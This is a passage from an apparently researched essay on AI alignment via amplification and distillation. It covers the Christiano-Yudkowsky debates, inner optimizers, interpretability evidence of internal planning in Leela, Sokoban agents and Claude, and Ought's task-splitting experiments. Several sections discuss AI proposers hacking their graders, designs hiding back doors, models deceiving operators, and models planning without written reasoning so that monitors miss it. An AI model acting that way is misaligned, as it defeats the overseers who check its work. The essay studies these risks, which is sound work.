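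In his scheme, three copies of the worker discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy fails independently 1 per cent of the time, two or more fail at once about 0.03 per cent of the time. When just one fails, the other two can outvote it, provided they recognise each other's proposals as good.

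The scheme works only if voting removes errors faster than splitting tasks adds them. Suppose each round makes an answer depend on ten workers and then takes a vote among three such answers, with the sound copies always recognising each other. If a worker fails 0.1 per cent of the time, the answer fails about 1 per cent of the time, and voting cuts this to 0.03 per cent. The next round therefore starts from a more reliable worker. But if a worker fails 1 per cent of the time, the answer fails nearly 10 per cent of the time, and voting cuts this only to about 2.6 per cent, so each round makes the worker less reliable. In this example, the starting failure rate has to be below about a third of one per cent for the rounds to improve reliability.

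Christiano expected real voting to do less well than this. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies can't recognise good answers other than their own, voting leaves the failure rate at 1 per cent. Long plans are harder still, because once the group has adopted one member's plan, the others can't take over when that member fails unless they understand the plan too. The copies also need roughly equal abilities, because a much cleverer bad copy could propose something whose faults the others can't see.

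Voting also depends on the copies making different mistakes. One commenter pointed out that three identical agents can't usefully check each other, and Christiano agreed that the scheme relies on their errors being independent. If all three misread the units on the valve page, they will all vote for it. A search makes this worse because it picks out the pages they all get wrong.

Another commenter thought that mistakes by an AI with a bad model of the world would usually be correlated in this way. Christiano had hoped to train models to stay very far from anything irreversibly destructive, so that ordinary mistakes, even correlated ones, would be recoverable. The commenter doubted that this could work for an AI helping to prevent a nuclear war, since every decision would then involve avoiding catastrophe. Christiano replied that he was only trying to avoid a certain class of failures, not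 to find the best possible policy.

### Making attacks harder to find

Christiano's security amplification addresses inputs that reliably fool a worker. He measured a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly. Each round of amplification has to multiply that difficulty, because adding a fixed amount would take too many rounds. If each round makes such inputs ten times rarer, six rounds reduce their frequency from one in a million to one in a trillion. If each round added only the original system's difficulty, the same improvement would take about a million rounds.

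Christiano saw this as one of the most plausible ways to get the benefits of a very large search safely, because fairly weak but trustworthy workers could then score the results. His proposed method was meta-execution, in which each worker sees only small pieces of the input and decides how to build a representation of the rest.

One of Christiano's examples was a worker who fails badly when shown the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this weakness, so nobody can filter the phrase out. Under meta-execution, one worker handles each word and others receive only a description of how the words fit together, so the workers can understand the sentence without anyone reading the whole of it. The workers also vary their own wording at random. Instead of just writing the phrase, an attacker has to create a situation in which some worker is likely to produce it.

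A persuasive but wrong argument is harder to handle, because someone has to evaluate it eventually. Christiano suggested that a worker could read a record of the evaluation, with entries such as "I concluded that this follows from those two premises", and ask whether those steps should have convinced anyone. Other workers could examine each step in the same way. An argument might pass every such check and still be wrong. Christiano had trouble imagining a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that people would be right to call such an argument unreasonable.

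Some judgments are intuitions that people can't break down further. For these, Christiano proposed asking the same question in many slightly different forms and treating the answers as evidence rather than as final judgments. In the heart valve example, if workers score ten rewritten versions of the page, a trick that depends on one odd choice of units is likely to fail in most of them. This method wouldn't help if the workers all believed the same false theory of how blood clots, because the mistake would affect every score.

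The method requires people who are already fairly hard to fool, and it removes only weaknesses that the system inherited from them. Training may add others, and an attacker could still target the program that the workers run together. Christiano later added a note that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

### An evaluator that knows what the search knows

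Christiano's later idea of universality addresses this possibility. Informally, an evaluator is universal for a class of programs if it knows everything any of them knows and we would trust its beliefs over theirs. Suppose an AI proposes a computer design with a hidden back door. If the AI knows the back door will work, a universal evaluator knows it too and can reject the design. A model trained to write stories might also copy a passage from an obscure book. An evaluator that couldn't search every book might miss the copying, but a universal one would know the source because the model does.

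In 2019 Christiano applied this to HCH. In a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people, selection for ideas that spread well could be much stronger than the selection that produced humans. He proposed a filtered version of HCH. Before returning an answer, it looks for the best argument that the reasoning behind the answer was harmful, then checks whether that argument is right. It does this three times, and if the answer fails by majority vote, it returns a special symbol instead.

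Suppose an ordinary computation turns harmful once in a million runs, and each check turns harmful once in 100,000 because it is ten times larger. If three checks fail independently, a majority of them fails about three times in ten billion, so very little harmful reasoning gets through. Voting works better here than in the earlier scheme because the copies only have to answer a yes-or-no question, not agree on a plan. As before, the difficult cases are inputs that make all the checks fail together.

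If a program plans to trick a universal evaluator, Christiano's definition implies that we have no reason to expect the plan to succeed, but it still might. For example, the program could make an assumption that the evaluator rightly considers silly but that happens to be true. Someone who tries enough programs will eventually find one that is lucky in this way, just as the search for a valve finds the misleading page. Christiano's answer was to treat the selection as part of the program, so that the evaluator also has to know whatever the selection has revealed. This correctly accounts for the number of programs tried, but it is a demanding requirement, because ten million scores can contain information about the evaluator's blind spots that the evaluator doesn't know how to extract.

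Christiano called the definition preliminary. He thought none of the practical systems he listed would plausibly be universal without further mechanisms, and he worried most about opaque programs that work well for reasons nobody can explain. He later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which now hopes to detect structure as it forms in a model during training and use it to estimate how the model will behave.

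### A process that aims at approval

Yudkowsky raised a more direct version of the problem in 2018. He suggested that a large enough group of workers might end up running a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best-scoring candidates, varies them and scores them again. If the candidates were scored by the workers' approval, and the process was much smarter than the workers, he expected the process to hack them by default, because people "are not secure systems".

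An evaluator that looks secure against random proposals may be easy to fool with a search that works in stages. Suppose a page fools the workers completely only if it contains four particular phrases, each with a one in 100 chance of appearing. A random search needs about 100 million pages to find all four together. But if each phrase raises the score a little by itself, a search that keeps its best page and varies one phrase at a time needs only about 400 tries.

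Christiano agreed that such a search would defeat amplification, but he rejected the idea that a very smart process would face much weaker judges. He argued that developers can use a system nearly as smart as the new AI to guide its training, and that amplification is supposed to make the judge smarter than the AI it is training. He said that Yudkowsky and Soares tended to assume a huge gap between the judge and the AI, which seemed unreasonable to him even if amplification failed.

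A smarter judge still needs to know what to look for. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run it and confirm that it works, but it is much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. He thought exact imitation of a trusted person would avoid it, because the copy would have only that person's properties, but that exact imitation would be harder than outdoing the person. For instance, a program that plays Go exactly like a past master is harder to build than one that beats the master.

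Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on exact imitation. He wanted the smarter overseer to inspect the weaker model's reasoning, perhaps through a second model that shares some of the weaker model's weights and produces explanations. Developers would also look for situations where the model was especially likely to do harm. He said that if either of these proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

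In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to pairing a proposer with a grader at all. He imagined one child who wants to work hard at school and another who wants only a high rating from his mother. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets smarter, he studies how his mother judges plans and finds that odd scribbles on a blackboard would make her rate a plan at ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Turner thought this would happen even with very simple goals, such as planting flowers, so the complexity of human values can't be the cause.

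One possible defence is to make the grader smarter along with the proposer, since judging a proposal is usually easier than inventing one. Turner replied that judging isn't easier when the proposer knows how the grader works and designs its proposals to exploit that. He suspected that even a person couldn't safely grade another person who cared only about the grade, and he saw no reason to expect this to improve as both got smarter.

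Turner was criticizing AI that aims for a high grade. He had no objection to someone thinking of five plans for the day and choosing the one that sounds most fun, or to using grades in training if the model ends up aiming at the task itself. Sampling a modest number of human-like proposals is similar to choosing among five plans, but Turner said that an exhaustive search over long plans would find the grader's flaws even without an agent trying to please the grader. Christiano's scheme therefore avoids this criticism only if the selection is weak relative to how hard the evaluator is to fool, and if distillation doesn't produce a model that aims for high ratings.

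### Plans that people can't check

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in his June 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe. He wrote that no powerful AI could produce an output that would save the world and that people could check before using it. He argued that a plan people couldn't have made relies on facts they don't know, so they can't work out all its effects.

In his answer that month, Christiano called this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He said it doesn't fit experience in research and development, where checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field. For example, engineers who could never have designed a heart valve can still run it on a test bench for the equivalent of ten years of use.

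His point is convincing for things that people can test in parts and fix afterwards. It is weaker for a plan that can be tried only once and depends on how governments and rival laboratories react. Ordinary engineering is also an imperfect guide because few engineers try to deceive the people testing their work, and an AI system might. Yudkowsky's claim has a gap too. It is about what people can check, but the evaluator in an amplified system is a tree of workers. If those workers can divide up the checking, together they may understand consequences that no person could. The two sides disagree about whether checking can be divided this way, as they do about other kinds of work.

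In the AI Impacts interview, Christiano listed things that could change his mind, including whether AIs become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight.

### Safe but too weak

In November 2021, Hubinger posted a sketch of how alignment might succeed with methods like those already in use. He wanted to train a myopic model, meaning that its only goal is to answer the current question correctly, and have it output whatever HCH would say. One commenter took Yudkowsky to believe in a kind of conservation law, under which a plan can reliably bring about chosen results far away only if something has reasoned about those results. On this view, a group of myopic workers that produces such a plan must be running a reasoner that isn't myopic.

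Hubinger agreed that a pivotal act probably requires thinking about distant results, but he argued that a myopic model could do that thinking. It could reason about the future to answer correctly, without trying to bring about any particular future. Another participant, arguing as Yudkowsky might, objected that a model that faithfully copies a deceptive process will be deceptive too. Hubinger accepted this and said the solution is to copy something that isn't deceptive, such as HCH.

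In 2021, someone suggested that Yudkowsky would consider HCH, the ideal form of amplification, either dangerous or, more realistically, too weak. Hubinger, one of the people who had done most to develop amplification, replied that he tended to think HCH was not dangerous but was "likely insufficiently capable". Elsewhere in the thread he called a truly amplified person very likely to be safe and superhuman, though probably not fully competitive. The two remarks are compatible, since a system can exceed any person and still fall behind AIs built with fewer restrictions.

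To make up the difference, he suggested having the model output the hypothesis *h* that maximises

*P*(*h*) × *P*(data | *h*),

where *P*(*h*) is how plausible HCH finds the hypothesis before it sees the data, and the other factor is how well the hypothesis predicts the data. Hubinger thought this would be much more powerful and still safe for a myopic model to optimise. But it is again a search over proposals with HCH as part of the evaluator. If HCH overrates one hypothesis in a trillion, a search over far more than a trillion is likely to find one of those mistakes, and a myopic model will report it as readily as a correct answer.

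A participant then described the plan in terms of a trusted man called Bob. If developers could copy Bob into software and run him a million times faster, he would have a million years to plan a pivotal act within a year. The participant expected Yudkowsky to ask where anyone would find a Bob they trusted that much. Yudkowsky answered that the copying was the bigger problem. He said nobody would have a copy accurate enough for that much work until many years after the world had otherwise ended, and imperfect copies doing it would kill everyone. Hubinger agreed that a model which merely behaves like Bob isn't safe to amplify, and said his plan depended on knowing what the model was trying to do. Yudkowsky added that sufficiently complicated uses would eventually break even a perfect copy of Bob, but he expected HCH schemes to fail long before that.

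## Game-playing programs and the search inside trained networks

Yudkowsky's distrust of imperfect copies comes from his view of what training puts inside a network, which he and Christiano argued about on Facebook in 2017. As Yudkowsky described it, Christiano treated "learn this function" as a basic operation that machine learning could perform faithfully, and hoped to build something safe out of many such operations. Yudkowsky expected the first sufficiently large operation to be deadly, so nobody would get to perform a second.

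He again reasoned from natural selection, which had produced human brains with aims of their own. To predict complicated human judgments, he argued, a learner must be able to select among many candidate programs as complex as a person, and whatever it selects will think about as powerfully as a person. He concluded that such a learner was bound to contain an inner optimizer. This step is the weakest, because training that could select a mind with its own aims might instead select one that only answers the question. But developers can't tell the two apart by their answers alone, since both may give the same answers during training.

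Christiano accepted most of this description, including the claim that an arbitrarily large black box would kill the people dealing with it, but he planned to avoid ever facing one. He wrote that people can build an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before anyone builds one with an IQ of 200. Training changes a network's weights a little at a time, so he expected ability to rise almost continuously. Each new system would then be only slightly smarter than its overseer, and developers would have to preserve alignment at each step instead of adding it at the end.

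Preserving alignment over many steps requires each step to be very reliable. If each of 100 steps has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the system aligned, the chance that all of them succeed is only 37 per cent. At 99.99 per cent per step, it is 99 per cent. An overseer can sometimes catch a mistake made at an earlier step, which would improve these odds, but not if the faulty system has become the overseer.

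Buck Shlegeris, who later co-wrote the technical paper on amplification, guessed Yudkowsky would answer that the learner needed for the first step might already be powerful enough to contain an inner optimizer, and that the whole sequence might be so slow that someone else would build the dangerous system directly. Christiano replied that the first step needed only a subhuman AI of the kind that existed in 2017, and asked anyone who thought such systems couldn't take part to say exactly what they couldn't do. Shlegeris guessed that Yudkowsky would expect these systems to need attention, memory and hierarchical planning first, and would expect those additions to bring inner optimizers with them. Developers have since built attention, which lets one part of a network draw on information in another, into nearly every large model, so researchers can now look for inner optimizers in models that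 have it.

Christiano thought AlphaGo Zero, then new, had removed much of the doubt about feasibility, because its training produced a series of increasingly strong players, each learning to imitate the next. He still counted inner optimizers among his worst concerns.

### How AlphaGo Zero alternates search and imitation

AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a board position and gives two outputs. One is *p*, a probability for each legal move, and the other is *v*, a prediction of who will win. The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest *p*. It first runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. At each point along the line, the simulation takes the move *a* with the highest value of

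*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *p*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

*Q*(*a*) is the average result so far of the simulations that tried the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of those simulations, *N* is the total for all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. A move therefore gets priority if it has gone well or if the network rates it highly, and it loses some of that priority each time a simulation tries it. When a simulation reaches a new position at the end of its line of moves, the network supplies *p* and *v* for that position, and the program includes *v* in the averages for all the moves that led there. This procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search.

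The network then learns from the search. If *p* gave move A 60 per cent and move B 10 per cent, but B led to better positions and received 1,120 of the 1,600 visits, training moves *p* for B from 10 towards 70 per cent. The program also plays each game to the end and trains *v* to predict the winner. A better *p* and *v* make the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from. According to DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo Zero started from random play and later won 100 games to 0 against the published version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion.

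Christiano's post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* draws the same comparison as Cotra's summary, in which tree search corresponds to amplification and training *p* corresponds to distillation. He stressed that AlphaGo Zero repeatedly applies a procedure for improving a player until the procedure no longer changes the player. If developers could find a procedure that made an assistant more capable and kept it aligned, they could use the same loop. He wrote that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world wouldn't preserve alignment, but that letting a well-meaning system "think longer" might.

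### What the rules of Go supply

Yudkowsky answered in 2018 that the comparison left out what made AlphaGo Zero work. People understood tree search, had programmed it, and knew that running it for longer gives better moves. The network only learned to shorten part of the calculation. The program kept playing to win because a formal rule at the end of the search defined winning.

For contrast, he imagined a Go player that consists only of a recurrent network, which can run repeatedly on its own previous state. Its moves improve somewhat as it runs. A developer trains a second network to directly produce the state the first reaches after 100 rounds, runs the second for another 200, and trains a third to produce the resulting state. This loop resembles amplification, but if the original network stops improving at the level of a decent amateur, each new network only reaches that level faster.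 The networks get no outside feedback on whether their moves have become better or worse.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected that people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had little time. So the analogy with Go doesn't settle the limits of amplification, which depend on whether workers who each have little time can build on one another's thinking.

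A commenter on Christiano's post made a point close to Yudkowsky's, that every simulated game of Go has a winner, even if both players move at random, so the search always receives some information from outside the network. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded in this sense and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of why he and his colleagues ran experiments on algorithmic puzzles.

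The analogy is weaker still as evidence about safety. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) points out that people measure a Go program's success on a single axis, and so don't separate how capable it is from whether it is aligned. A Go program that became more capable while pursuing something other than winning would just look like a worse Go program. AlphaGo Zero shows that a loop of search and imitation can take a system from random play to far beyond any human, but it can't show that such a loop preserves an aim nobody has written down.

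Later in 2018, Yudkowsky also questioned the imitation step. He thought Christiano kept reasoning as if training for X produces X, when it produces something that mostly conforms to X but has "weird squiggles". For example, tiny changes to an ordinary picture could already make an image classifier label it as something absurd. He thought a system under heavy optimisation would keep running into such squiggles, that large ones could be inner optimizers, and that no realistic increase in computing power would remove them. Christiano compared alignment to writing a cryptography library, which takes a lot of work at first but afterwards needs only larger security settings as computers get faster. He thought alignment had more than a one in three chance of scaling this way, and believed Yudkowsky gave it less than one in ten.

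### Strong play without search at the board

Experimenters can measure what search contributes to a game program by switching the search off and letting the network choose moves alone. The table gives Elo ratings. A player rated *D* points below an opponent is expected to score 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. The chess ratings come from a tournament in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). The tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same design, and the versions with search ran 400 simulations per move.

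| Program | Network alone | With search | Expected score of the network alone against the version with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | About 1 point in 200,000 games |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | About 1 point in 55 games |
| Leela (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | About 1 point in 27 games |

The Go figure is only a rough estimate, since nobody could play enough games to check it. Search still adds a great deal in every case, but the networks are fairly strong without it. AlphaGo Zero's network, running no simulations, had a rating close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

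That strength came from search during training. The probabilities the network gives to moves are predictions of what a search of 1,600 simulations would favour, so the network retains what it learned from millions of earlier searches even when search is switched off during play.

Ruoss and colleagues did the same thing deliberately with transformers, the kind of network behind language models. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The 15.3 billion estimates, at 50 milliseconds each, took the equivalent of about 24 years of continuous computing on one machine. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. The largest, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also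 solved 95.4 per cent of the test puzzles, about the same as AlphaZero with search. Memorisation can't explain these results, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

The copy was still weaker than the original. Its tournament rating was 2,299, against 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates, a gap that predicts about one point for the copy in 12 games against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect distillation was out of reach and suggested that larger networks alone might not close the gap.

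This program searches only one move ahead. To choose a move, it runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, which meets Arbital's definition of goal-directed search. Stockfish did the deeper search beforehand. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to predict directly the move Stockfish would choose. These networks don't visibly list options, so any search they do is internal.

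In 2021, Andy Jones measured how training trades off against search in AlphaZero-style programs that play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. For every tenfold increase in computing spent on training, a program could reach the same strength with about 15 times less computing during play. A hundredfold increase would therefore cut the computing needed per move from 225 units to about one. The extra training reduces total computing only if the program plays enough games. But AlphaZero-style training itself relies heavily on search, so Jones replaced search during play with earlier search during training and did not eliminate the need for it.

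Leela's developers have since built larger transformers to improve playing strength. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) contrasts this aim with that of Ruoss and colleagues, who wanted to see how much of a search a network could absorb. One of its examples is a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Looking ahead move by move is a poor way to recognise a fortress, because nothing changes within the number of moves a program can examine. The network found the only saving move and judged the position a draw. In a case like this, a learned pattern may do better than deeper search.

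These programs show that a system can choose moves at grandmaster level without running a deep search when it chooses them. That counts against premise 2 of the objection, which says that finding plans beyond human reach is strong goal-directed search, only if the premise requires the search to happen at the time of choosing. Every one of these systems still depended on a strong search somewhere in its history. Amplification followed by distillation similarly trains a fast model on the output of a slower process. But chess has an engine that can label 15 billion moves, and nobody has anything similar for inventing a new field of engineering. Distillation may also put a search inside the network, a separate question that researchers have examined most closely in Leela.

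### Look-ahead inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of Leela's network with no search around it. The network has 109 million weights in 15 layers. It learned to copy the results of tree searches run by an earlier version, so it is a distilled model in much the same sense as Christiano's. It has a rating of over 2,600 on Lichess, and it might play this well either by working out future moves or by applying a huge collection of rules of thumb about the current position.

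The network's design makes it easier to tell look-ahead from rules of thumb. It keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and attention heads copy information from one square to another. If the network works out future moves, traces of them might appear in the activations for the squares where the pieces land. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. Looking ahead would make h4 important, but a rule of thumb about the current position would be unlikely to single it out.

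Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, dropped those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, and kept about 22,500 that the full network solved. They then made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, which altered the best move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran the full network on the original position and replaced its activations on a single square with those from the altered position. The third move in each puzzle is the player's own next move, after the opponent's reply. Replacing the tenth-layer activations on the square where that move lands (h4 in the example) would cut a 50 per cent probability for the correct first move to about 13 per cent. The effect was much smaller on the other 61 squares, even when they took the most influential one in each puzzle.

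One attention head often carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues set that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of puzzles, this did at least as much damage as cutting a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together did much less damage. They also trained a simple program to read the third move from the network's activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when applied to an untrained copy of the network.

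This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in hard positions with a single best line. Look-ahead is most likely in those positions, and the results are little evidence of how often the network uses it elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues couldn't fully describe the procedure. They also tested only one line of play at a time, so they didn't show that the network compares alternatives, as Arbital's definition requires.

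*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) partly fills that gap. Cruz found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and found evidence that it processes several possible lines of play. The extent of both depends heavily on the position. These findings considerably strengthen the case for calling it search. Nobody programmed the look-ahead into the network, so it comes close to being an inner optimizer in the sense used here, though it serves the same purpose as the process it was copied from.

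So distillation by copying can recreate inside a model some of the search that produced its training data. This supports premise 4, that splitting up the work doesn't remove the search, and weakens the hope that a model which only copies answers won't learn to plan. But Leela's look-ahead is confined to chess, and it isn't evidence that copying honest workers would produce a search for something those workers don't want.

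### Solutions that the network finds and discards

A search inside a network also does not necessarily determine the network's output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move Leela would have played if it had stopped after each layer. Play gets stronger with depth, and the rating rises from 1,670 just before the last layer to 2,268 after it. Yet in many puzzles, an earlier layer ranks the winning move first and the final output replaces it with another move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, more than one for every three that the network solved under the same selection rules. In nearly half of them, the winning line ended in checkmate.

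They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as before. The network still represented the third move, and cutting the same connection still reduced the probability of the correct first move. The error arose later, in the last layers, which favour safe play. That is sensible in most games, but in 87 per cent of these puzzles the solution involves giving up material, and in 68 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead.

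To test that explanation, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that it put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. The adjusted network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved. The researchers ran these causal tests on only one network, and they measured caution with formulas from an old version of Stockfish, which may not match what the network computes.

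If the forgotten puzzles had come up in training, the network would have received the right answers. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's own training search on them, it put an average of 93 per cent of its visits on the correct move. The network had learned a heuristic that fitted the positions it saw in training, and applied it to positions where the heuristic fails. This is a small, well-documented case of what Yudkowsky called a squiggle, where training for X produces something that mostly conforms to X.

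This particular squiggle makes the network more cautious and involves no hidden aim. In amplification, it would most directly reduce capability. A tree of workers might find an unusual plan that is the best one, and the distilled model might find it too but then recommend something conventional. The same finding should also worry an auditor who judges a model by its answers, because a model can have an ability that never shows in its output. In Leela, a fairly crude adjustment brought out much of this hidden ability. Sandmann and colleagues mention similar overrides in language models, where the correct answer is readable in the middle layers but the final layers replace it with one that agrees with the user.

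### Plans in Sokoban and in verse

Leela learned by copying a search, but an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban shows that planning can also develop without a search to copy. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Thomas Bush and colleagues studied the agent, which DeepMind had introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network trained only by reward, with no built-in model of the game or built-in planning procedure.

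Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple programs to predict, from the activations for each square, whether the agent would later step there or push a box from there, and in which direction. Together, these predictions form a map of the agent's intended route, which fills in over several rounds of computation before the agent moves. The researchers could also make the agent follow a different route by writing it into the activations, even when that route was longer than the one the agent would otherwise have taken. During training, the plans emerged at about the same time as the agent began to do better when given extra time before acting, which is another sign of planning.

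Taufeeque and colleagues describe the procedure in more detail in a further study of such an agent. Some of the network's weights encode how each action changes a position on the grid. The network uses them to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and lets another route take over. This procedure comes close to Arbital's definition of goal-directed search. It is the clearest example here of an inner optimizer, and training on results produced it. But the evidence concerns a small network in a grid world, where researchers know all the rules and can work out the right plan themselves.

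Language models learn mainly to predict text, so it was less obvious that they would plan at all. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method called circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the network with a more readable approximation and tracks how its components, called features, affect one another. In one test, the model had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green".

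The model therefore chose the end of the line first and wrote towards it. People who write couplets plan their rhymes, so this fits Yudkowsky's point that a model may have to learn how people reason in order to predict what they write. The plan covered only a single line of verse, though. Anthropic's researchers also reported that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it explains an approximation of the model, which may leave out something important.

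Planning appeared in a network that copied search results, in one that learned from rewards and in one trained mostly on text. This partly confirms the prediction that Shlegeris attributed to Yudkowsky in 2017, since networks with attention and memory do develop internal planning, and Leela's look-ahead runs through attention heads. Researchers found no plan directed against the people who had trained the network in any of these cases. Yudkowsky's fear was about much more powerful systems, so the harmlessness of these networks is only weak evidence against it. However, the existence of internal search is no longer evidence for it.

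### Whether anyone can certify that a network contains no search

Christiano needs a way to check distilled models. One of his early ideas was to train a million varied predictors, in the hope that at least one would have faithful prediction as its only goal, and to test them against reality wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky objected that this would take a million times the resources of training one. Christiano agreed that such a slowdown would be fatal, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal too. By 2018 he had grown pessimistic about any version of the idea and more hopeful about verifying networks and looking inside them.

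Examining a network's internals works much better for finding search than for ruling it out. Jenner and colleagues left out every puzzle that Leela failed, because the network might have been looking ahead along some other line, and they couldn't have shown this without knowing which line. They also needed a good guess about where the network would store future moves. If they had guessed wrong, they might have missed look-ahead that was there. Chess researchers can get the best line from an engine, but someone checking a distilled model for plans to deceive its operators has no list of such plans to compare with the model's activations.

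Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has made the same point about misalignment in general. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as saying he is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little."

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the full mechanisms of its models by breaking them into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described a shift towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including tools that monitor a model's internal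 activity and investigations into why a model misbehaved. Certifying that a network contains no search would require something like the complete explanation that is no longer either team's main aim.

The need for one has since grown. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see what it is planning, but this only reveals planning that the model writes down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Anthropic already runs monitors on internal activity, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

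Developers might avoid the problem by allowing only kinds of network that they know can't contain a dangerous search. A commenter on Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post thought this would probably make development much slower. The commenter guessed that an amplified system with safe distillation had only a 5 per cent chance of taking no more than twice as long to build as an unrestricted general AI, and a 30 per cent chance of taking no more than ten times as long. The chess results suggest why such a restriction might hold a project back, since in the hard positions that Jenner and colleagues tested, damaging the look-ahead made Leela much less likely to find the right move.

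Christiano's scheme can tolerate search inside the networks as long as a monitor catches any search that works against the operators. The monitor could do this without explaining everything else in the network. So far, researchers have read plans reliably only where they knew beforehand what a good plan would look like. An overseer only slightly smarter than the model might often be able to work that out, as Christiano hoped in 2017, but for tasks humans can't do, the overseer would have to be an amplified system too.

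## Experiments in dividing tasks among people and language models

For an overseer built by amplification to judge more than a person can, many short pieces of work must add up to something no single worker could have done. Ought, a non-profit research group, began testing this on people in 2018. It used the term "factored cognition" for the idea that people can solve a complex problem by splitting it into small parts, each of which someone can handle without knowing what the whole problem is about. Its experiments were the most direct attempt to produce the demonstrations that Christiano had told Yudkowsky to expect.

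### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

Ought (2018) held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In six of the sessions, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each participant saw one small part of a problem, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or write subquestions for others. The work on each question formed a tree, as in HCH.

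A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought then added "oracles", people who knew the whole background and answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether dividing the task works. Christiano had proposed the same shortcut. Ought also suspected that the time limit was making participants frantic, and came to prefer limiting how much each of them could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

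The organisers were reluctant to draw conclusions, but said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". They were confident that participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem. The slowness isn't a serious objection by itself, since Christiano meant distillation to replace most of the tree. A bigger limitation is that one person can answer these questions in a few minutes, so the sessions couldn't show that a group can do more than its members can alone.

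Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, had much better results with another exercise from the same period. He built question-answering software that records how people split a question and reuses those steps when the same kind of question comes up again. He tried it on the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express any computation. Working through two small expressions by hand gave the software enough recorded steps to evaluate every other expression in the language. This was a small working version of the complexity proofs for HCH, in which workers carry out the rules of an already specified machine.

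### Programming in ten-minute turns

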